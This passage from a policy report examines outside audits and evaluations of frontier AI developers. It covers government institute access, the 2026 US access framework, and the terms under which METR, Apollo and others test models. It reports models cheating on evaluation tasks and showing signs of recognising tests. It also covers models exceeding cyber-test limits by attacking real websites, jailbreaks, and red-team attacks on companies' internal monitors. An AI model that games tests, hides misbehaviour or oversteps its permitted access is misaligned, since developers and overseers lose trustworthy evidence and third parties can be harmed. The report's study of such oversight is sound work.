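G42's promise is firm, has a yearly deadline, and is stronger than anything Google DeepMind has offered. The promised audit is in effect a compliance review, so an auditor could find that G42 had followed its framework perfectly without asking whether the framework was good enough. G42 also said it would seek outside experts' advice on its assessments, but only "as deemed appropriate".

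Eight months later, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) still used the future tense: "we will conduct annual external governance audits". It promised more detail on the following pages, but those pages name no auditor, date or standard. "External RAI [responsible AI] Auditing" appears in a list of 23 initiatives, some of which G42 had yet to start. Elsewhere the company wrote that efforts were "underway" to incorporate external audits.

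G42 was not yet late in October 2025, because its framework was less than a year old. On its summary page for the framework, G42 also placed "external collaboration" in the third phase of a rollout, and that phase would begin after twelve months. A copy of the company's *Publications* page from February 2026, when the first year ended, lists the framework, the transparency report and two papers on other subjects, but no audit. No audit seems to have come out in the ten months since.

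G42 and Anthropic have the highest scores for external audit. An auditor may have reported privately to G42, and Anthropic's compliance review may also have been reported privately to the company.

G42's 90% deserves some caution, even as a score for wording. Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 25% for its internal audits, partly because those audits are meant to check compliance rather than whether safeguards work. The external audits have the same stated purpose, though G42's promise to seek expert advice also counted towards the higher score. SaferAI's researchers disclose that their organisation helped write the G42 framework they were scoring. They also published their criteria and the reasons for each score, so readers can judge whether that connection affected the result.

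## Have government institutes been given the access they were promised?

Government institutes have received only some of the access they were promised, and the promise was vaguer than British ministers made it sound. Since 2024 the British and American institutes have tested several new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But the companies allowed this voluntarily, and neither the Bletchley statement of 2023 nor the announcement of the US agreements in 2024 sets a minimum period of access. In 2026 the US government restricted some models itself and refused to publish the terms of its new access scheme.

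### What companies agreed at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, stated the promise most firmly. In June 2023 he told a technology conference in London that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Time later reported that Sunak had persuaded company heads to grant access before release, so that a task force of officials could test the models for dangers.

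In November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched what is now the UK AI Security Institute. The UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quotes Sunak announcing a "historic agreement" with AI companies to "test the safety of their models before and after they are released". Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that he also said companies had agreed to "deepen access" to their models. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, noted that details were light.

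The agreement is a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten industry participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, who "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests. The tests "should" take place before and after deployment. The statement was exploratory for the companies, none of which committed in it to hand over a model, let alone a particular version by a particular date.

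The statement also gave Britain a weak claim to access most of the leading models. Governments recognised that they had a role in ensuring outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meant the United States. Britain's best claim was to the models of Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

### The 2024 reports of missing access

In April 2024 Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let the UK institute test them. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote in its newsletter's summary of the report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share models before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had shared them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping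 through hoops" in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

The report may have been wrong about some companies. Unnamed people at the institute and at one of the developers reportedly said in private that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early, but that they could not say more about unreleased products. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, which are not enough to establish which is correct.

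If the report was right, the companies had fallen short of what Sunak said they had promised, but not of the Bletchley statement. They bear some responsibility for the confusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both welcomed the new institute in the press release that included Sunak's claim. Neither mentioned giving it a model, and neither seems to have corrected Sunak publicly.

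Anthropic had given the UK institute pre-release access by June 2024, when it announced that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart.

### The US agreements and the joint tests

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK AI Safety Institute.

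This was much more specific than Bletchley, since it named the companies, the recipient and the stage at which access would come. But the memoranda are not legally binding, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out. NIST's announcement also doesn't define a "major" model or say how long before release the institute would get it, so a company could hand over a model three days before launch without contradicting the announcement.

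Two joint tests with the UK institute followed that autumn.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | o1 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes' report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Scope | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development |
| Duration | A "limited" period before release, length not given | A "limited" period before release, length not given |
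| Share of 40 public cyber challenges solved in the US tests | 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model |
| Stated limits | Preliminary findings, with limited time and resources | Preliminary findings, with limited time and resources |

In the most worrying result, US testers tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and in most cases Claude gave answers it should have withheld. The institutes said this was consistent with research on other companies' models. They shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, but the public could not read them until four weeks after it. The institutes gave no opinion on whether Anthropic should have waited.

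The cyber scores compare each model with competing models on the same challenges. The institutes used their own tests and did not set out to apply the definitions in OpenAI's safety framework, so the scores don't show whether o1 had reached a threshold in that framework.

Closer cooperation later produced more practical results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that US government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to control systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute used non-public information about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

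### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental", and published a model card about three weeks later. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by launching the model without key safety information. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of more powerful AI, published the letter.

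Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent safety checks by the UK institute and other outside testers. Google could truthfully have said this even if the testing began in April, so the reply doesn't establish whether the institute had the model before the launch. Google does not appear to have published anything that shows earlier access.

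Even if the institute got the model late, Google probably did not break the Seoul commitments on access. The commitments' clause on outside evaluations is discretionary and mentions developers' home governments, which for Google means the US government. The lawmakers had a stronger case on disclosure, because Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities. Google could answer that the commitments set no deadline for this, but a safety report is much less useful to the public when millions of people may already be using the model.

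The "experimental" label added to the problem. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported concern among civil society groups that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a novel way. If a company can treat an experimental launch as not a full release, it can make a model public first and do what it promised to do "before release" later. Tying the promise to the first day anyone outside the company can use a model would avoid this.

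Hersey also observed that no rulebook bound developers to share their models for evaluation.

### The US institute's new names and mission

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology abroad. It could therefore still test the most dangerous capabilities, but it now also had to promote the interests of the companies whose models it tested, which would be awkward for an auditor.

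The centre has since changed its name for the second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported that a director was hired and fired within days in April and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

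Two former officials say the government recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The administration has also reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre may still be testing as much as before, and Anthropic listed it among its testers in July, but it no longer publishes its findings.

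### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on AI and cybersecurity. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Under the order, agencies had to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the strongest models, both within 60 days.

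The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

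The 30 days are counted back from the first release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. Suppose a company plans to give a model to 20 banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government's access could start on 1 September, two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered only two days would also comply with the order.

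The order covers a narrower range of dangers than the 2024 agreements. Whether a model is covered depends on its measured cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could fall outside the scheme. CAISI also has no leading role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency run the process, and they consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST.

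The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway unless an existing statute or a new one from Congress allowed it.

### Anthropic's withdrawn models and OpenAI's delayed one

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used existing powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July.

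On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request and did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

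The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing without a law. OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calling the programme a "de facto involuntary" regime of licensing or preapproval.

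A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same article reported that the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could use the latest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the measures against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the absence of legal limits, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, criticised the lack of preparation and called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in comments that PYMNTS reprinted.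 He said the government had not hired the experts it needed for this work.

These events change what "voluntary" access means. Before June 2026, a company that refused to share a model risked some bad publicity, but now it might reasonably fear losing the right to sell the model.

### The secret framework

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

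Some of the terms leaked. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Industry executives said bypassing the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

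The exemption for open models may help American developers compete with Chinese ones, but it is odd as a safety measure. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one, because a company can withdraw or restrict a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement about the documents in September, but the government still declined to produce the key ones. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*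 (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal communications.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyber benchmark could show attackers what a model is good at and let developers train for the test. It is less clear why the public can't know which models the framework covers or how long the government has access to them. Without knowing those terms, outsiders can't tell whether a company has honoured the arrangement or whether the government has treated competitors alike.

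The secrecy also affects Britain. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to American models, whatever their developers have promised.

### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK institute was still publishing detailed results on American models in December 2026. On 1 December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* described a test in which two OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network that was hardened and had no planted weakness. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Both models compromised the network without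 human help in every run they completed.

The institute concluded that this supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. This is an unusually direct outside check on a developer's own risk rating. But OpenAI had already chosen the more alarming rating, and an outside test is most valuable when a company says its model is below a threshold, because the company then has the most to gain from a mistake. The test also did not show whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough for a model this capable, since the institute had turned them off.

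### Can government testing replace an audit?

Government institutes have some of the qualities of a good auditor. They don't depend on developers for income, they can recruit people with security clearances, and they sometimes get access to versions of a model that no customer can use. They may well be better placed than any accounting firm to measure what a model can do.

Government institutes mostly examine models, while an audit would also examine the company's own tests, records and decisions. When the UK government launched its institute, it said the aim was not to declare any system "safe". An institute could also examine company records, but it would need the company's agreement or a legal power to demand them.

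Developers also have much control over what the institutes see. Anthropic no longer promises to tell the US government when a model needs stronger protections. A model that a company uses only internally might never reach the institutes, since the 2024 agreements and the 2026 order both tie access to a release.

Readers can learn a lot from the British report on Astra, but they can't know how many other tests the institute has run without publishing the results. In the United States, the centre that co-wrote the 2024 reports has stopped publishing, and the tests under the new framework are classified.

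The UK institute is not a regulator and has no power to stop a release, and the American centre has no such power either. The Commerce Department did keep two models off the market for almost three weeks in 2026, but it used export law and published no standard that the models had failed. An auditor, by contrast, reports against a known standard and leaves the decision to others.

The Trump administration doesn't seem to regard its own testing as a substitute for audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the administration's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The plan is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it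 would monitor compliance.

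## What have private evaluators been allowed to test, see and publish?

Private evaluators have tested many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models, sometimes with the safeguards off and access to the model's written reasoning. Their contracts have usually let the company review their reports before publication. In autumn 2026 both companies began letting a few evaluators work inside their offices, where they can see much more. The companies can still redact much of the evidence behind the published findings.

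Most of these evaluators specialise. METR measures how well models work on their own over long tasks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and Irregular, a security company, tests their hacking ability. METR has disclosed the most about its work. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and the other three, on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

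### Three kinds of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods to answer a question, such as whether a model can deceive its overseers. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Groups studying cyberattacks and biology tested the model with and without safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may reveal that the model is doing badly on purpose.

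In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the company ran its tests and suggest improvements, but don't run the tests themselves. OpenAI uses this approach when a test requires equipment and skills that few organisations outside the big developers have.

Subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology specialists to devise scenarios for a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists then scored how much it would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

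Only an independent evaluation produces results from outside the company's own tests and surveys. Reviewers of a method mostly have to trust the company's description of what it did, and an expert's guess about how a novice would fare is weaker evidence than a trial with novices. A company could truthfully say outsiders had "assessed" its model after any of these three kinds of review.

### From contract to publication: GPT-5.6 Sol

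METR (2026) described its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from start to finish. The evaluation began with a nondisclosure agreement. In an account of its confidentiality measures, METR (2026) explained that, within METR, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including its developer and the testing dates, and that they refer to it by a codename.

OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex software for the tests, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about its safety practices.

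METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The attempt largely failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

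Although its own test gave no clear answer, METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to base it partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model misbehaving during internal use and told METR about the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR might worry that the model had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought a test shortly before release could not settle this question, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

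OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

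METR published its post on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners, so anyone could read it before the broad launch in July. METR's earlier report on GPT-4o is dated August 2024, three months after that model's release.

### The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. A malicious user can train such a model further to remove its refusals or improve its skills. OpenAI's staff therefore trained the model for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, as an attacker might, to see whether it could cross the High threshold in either area. Before the release, OpenAI invited METR and other outsiders to review the method.

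METR (2025) called the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and improve how OpenAI drew out the model's abilities or what tests it ran. They also had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines also invited suggestions about safeguards. OpenAI did not ask the reviewers whether it should release the weights, or what a better-funded attacker could do.

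METR first received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and test transcripts. The preliminary results were for a different model, o4-mini. METR also met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions, then submitted 17 recommendations.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count | High-urgency ones carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
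| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. The difference may come from one recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI listed the recommendations it declined, with its reasons, in an appendix to its model card.

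The most useful changes involved ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can deal with errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so METR thought the ProtocolQA result might decide whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the test because the earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate mistakes to the attacker's training data to bring the simulated attack closer to what ProtocolQA measures.

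OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It first answered that it uses a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

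According to OpenAI's account of the tests, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the adversarially trained model did not reach High. The reviewers improved those tests, but they couldn't check the last step of the argument, from the test results to that conclusion. A score of, say, 70% is little help to someone who doesn't know whether the limit was 65% or 90%.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about the review, and it asked for one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft when discussing these criteria. OpenAI considered its drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison. METR wrote that its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some evidence on the one high-urgency point where the two sides still disagreed.

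### How much time do evaluators get?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. METR said at the time that it had evaluated o3 over a relatively short period and with only simple software around the model, so o3 could probably do more than the tests had shown.

OpenAI gave different details in its answers to official and independent surveys. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. That addresses the complaint that outsiders test a model the public never uses, but not the complaint about testing time. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to GPT-4o for several months before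 launch. However, red-teamers look for many kinds of harmful behaviour, so their schedule may not match that of a group measuring dangerous capabilities.

METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, judging from a comment by METR employee Lucas Sato. METR published its report on 7 August, the day the model launched. OpenAI thus had some findings about a week before release, which would have been enough time to postpone the launch but not to do much new safety work without postponing it.

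Disclosures since then are more detailed, and several come from METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work.

| Outside work | Time | What outsiders could use | Disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o red-teaming, 2024 | "Several months" | Versions from different stages of training | OpenAI, to the OECD |
| Four-company risk exercise, February to March 2026 | Four-week assessment window | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chain of thought | METR |
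| Attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring, March 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Some of the systems that watch Anthropic's own AI agents | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Not disclosed | Final and "railfree" versions, with raw chain of thought | METR |
| Attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring, October 2026 | Three weeks, two people | The system that watches for misaligned behaviour | METR |

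The definite figures for 2026 all concern work inside the companies, which doesn't have to be done between a model's completion and its launch, so they don't show whether testing before release has become longer since the 2025 reports. METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before that model's deployment, in September. For testing before release, evaluators' access to models has become easier to document than the time they were given.

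Both three-week exercises found new vulnerabilities in systems that the companies were relying on to catch misbehaving models. METR worked on the second with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### Who pays, and who approves the report?

OpenAI offers to compensate all of its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators who accept it may still hope for another contract.

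METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even an evaluator that takes no payment depends on developers to keep giving it access to unreleased models, which donated money cannot buy.

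Control over publication is probably the bigger threat to independence. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, an evaluator may use its results for non-commercial research, but must submit the text to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. If a model is still unreleased when the evaluator wants to publish, anything the evaluator discovered by using it counts as OpenAI's confidential information.

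If an evaluator found that a new model could plan a biological attack, and OpenAI kept the model for internal use, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to publish the finding. Releasing the model would end this restriction, although the evaluator would still need approval for the text. The rule is therefore most restrictive for models that the public has no other way of learning about.

One of the excerpts also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator with that contract might need permission even to explain the conditions it worked under. Another excerpt is less strict and ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

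OpenAI defends its review of reports as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR agrees that a developer may reasonably check for leaks of intellectual property. OpenAI removed little in the cases METR has described. Sato listed what was cut from one report, apparently the one on GPT-5: longer extracts of the model's reasoning, some wording from an "assurance checklist", and context about the interim report. None of it affected the conclusions. The checklist mattered, though, because OpenAI's answers to it had increased METR's confidence in its measurements, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

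However, published reports can't show how often a company has blocked a report's publication. If an evaluator had accepted OpenAI's terms and OpenAI had refused permission to publish, outsiders might never learn that the report existed. Evaluators could expose at least some of these cases if they had the right to disclose that a review was under way, as METR did at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's guidance and the cyber incidents

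OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators state in every report which claim the test was meant to support. It says that a test of the most a model can do should use the best available software around the model, such as tools, memory and the ability to retry failed steps. A comparison between models should use the same conditions for each, even if those conditions hold some of them back.

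Test results also depend on how much computing the evaluator uses. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59% and was still improving. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported a score that understated the danger. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

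Evaluators should also look for things that distort results, such as refusals, tasks the model saw during training, cheating, and signs that the model recognises the test. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people checked the model's successes and removed those it had gained by cheating. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was being evaluated.

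This is good advice, and some of it works against OpenAI's commercial interest, since a thorough test is more likely to find a dangerous ability. But OpenAI wrote mostly about what evaluators should do and report. It set no minimum testing period and no limit on its own power to edit. Many of the recommended checks also depend on the developer. For example, an outsider can't look for deception in a chain of thought the company keeps private. OpenAI said it had given METR and Apollo access to its models' chain of thought since GPT-5.

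Two months later, evaluators' own safety precautions failed. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at the UK institute and at Irregular in which models went beyond the intended limits of cyber tests. The institute had allowed internet access to make its test realistic, and models from OpenAI and another developer used real online services in ways it had not authorised. At Irregular, the test environment had a setup error, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

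OpenAI announced that it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what should make a tester stop. It planned stricter rules but had not yet set them. Better isolation is clearly needed, but real attackers have internet access and work hard to remove safeguards, so evaluators' results will be less realistic if OpenAI makes it much harder for them to do the same. Strict conditions could also give a developer a respectable reason to turn down an unwelcome test.

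### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk from internal use before a release also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

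Anthropic was the first of the two to start. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

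The first big test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions had been made, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

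That is better than a silent edit, but readers must still rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same material might have reached a different view. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the report had prompted concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds better AI without people, and calls to regulate the practice. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that autumn, bringing its published reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments to five.

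OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November, have narrower assignments:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception.
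- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

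Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot assessment inside OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that it will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. This restriction removes much of the public benefit of working inside OpenAI, since outsiders can already test released models. The full findings, including those on internal models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question OpenAI's management about them.

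Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

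Evaluators have started to write such standards. METR proposes that outsiders regularly examine three things at each developer: incidents of misbehaviour, whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how fast AI is accelerating research. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, and will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

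## What do laws and official codes now require?

As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires an AI developer to have outsiders check its safety work. California requires large developers to describe any use of outside assessors, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so. An Illinois law will require a yearly audit starting in 2028. In the European Union, most leading developers have signed a code of practice that says outsiders should test their most capable models, with two exceptions. Two rival proposals for a US federal law would require outside evaluators, but only one would license them.

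### The audit in California's vetoed bill

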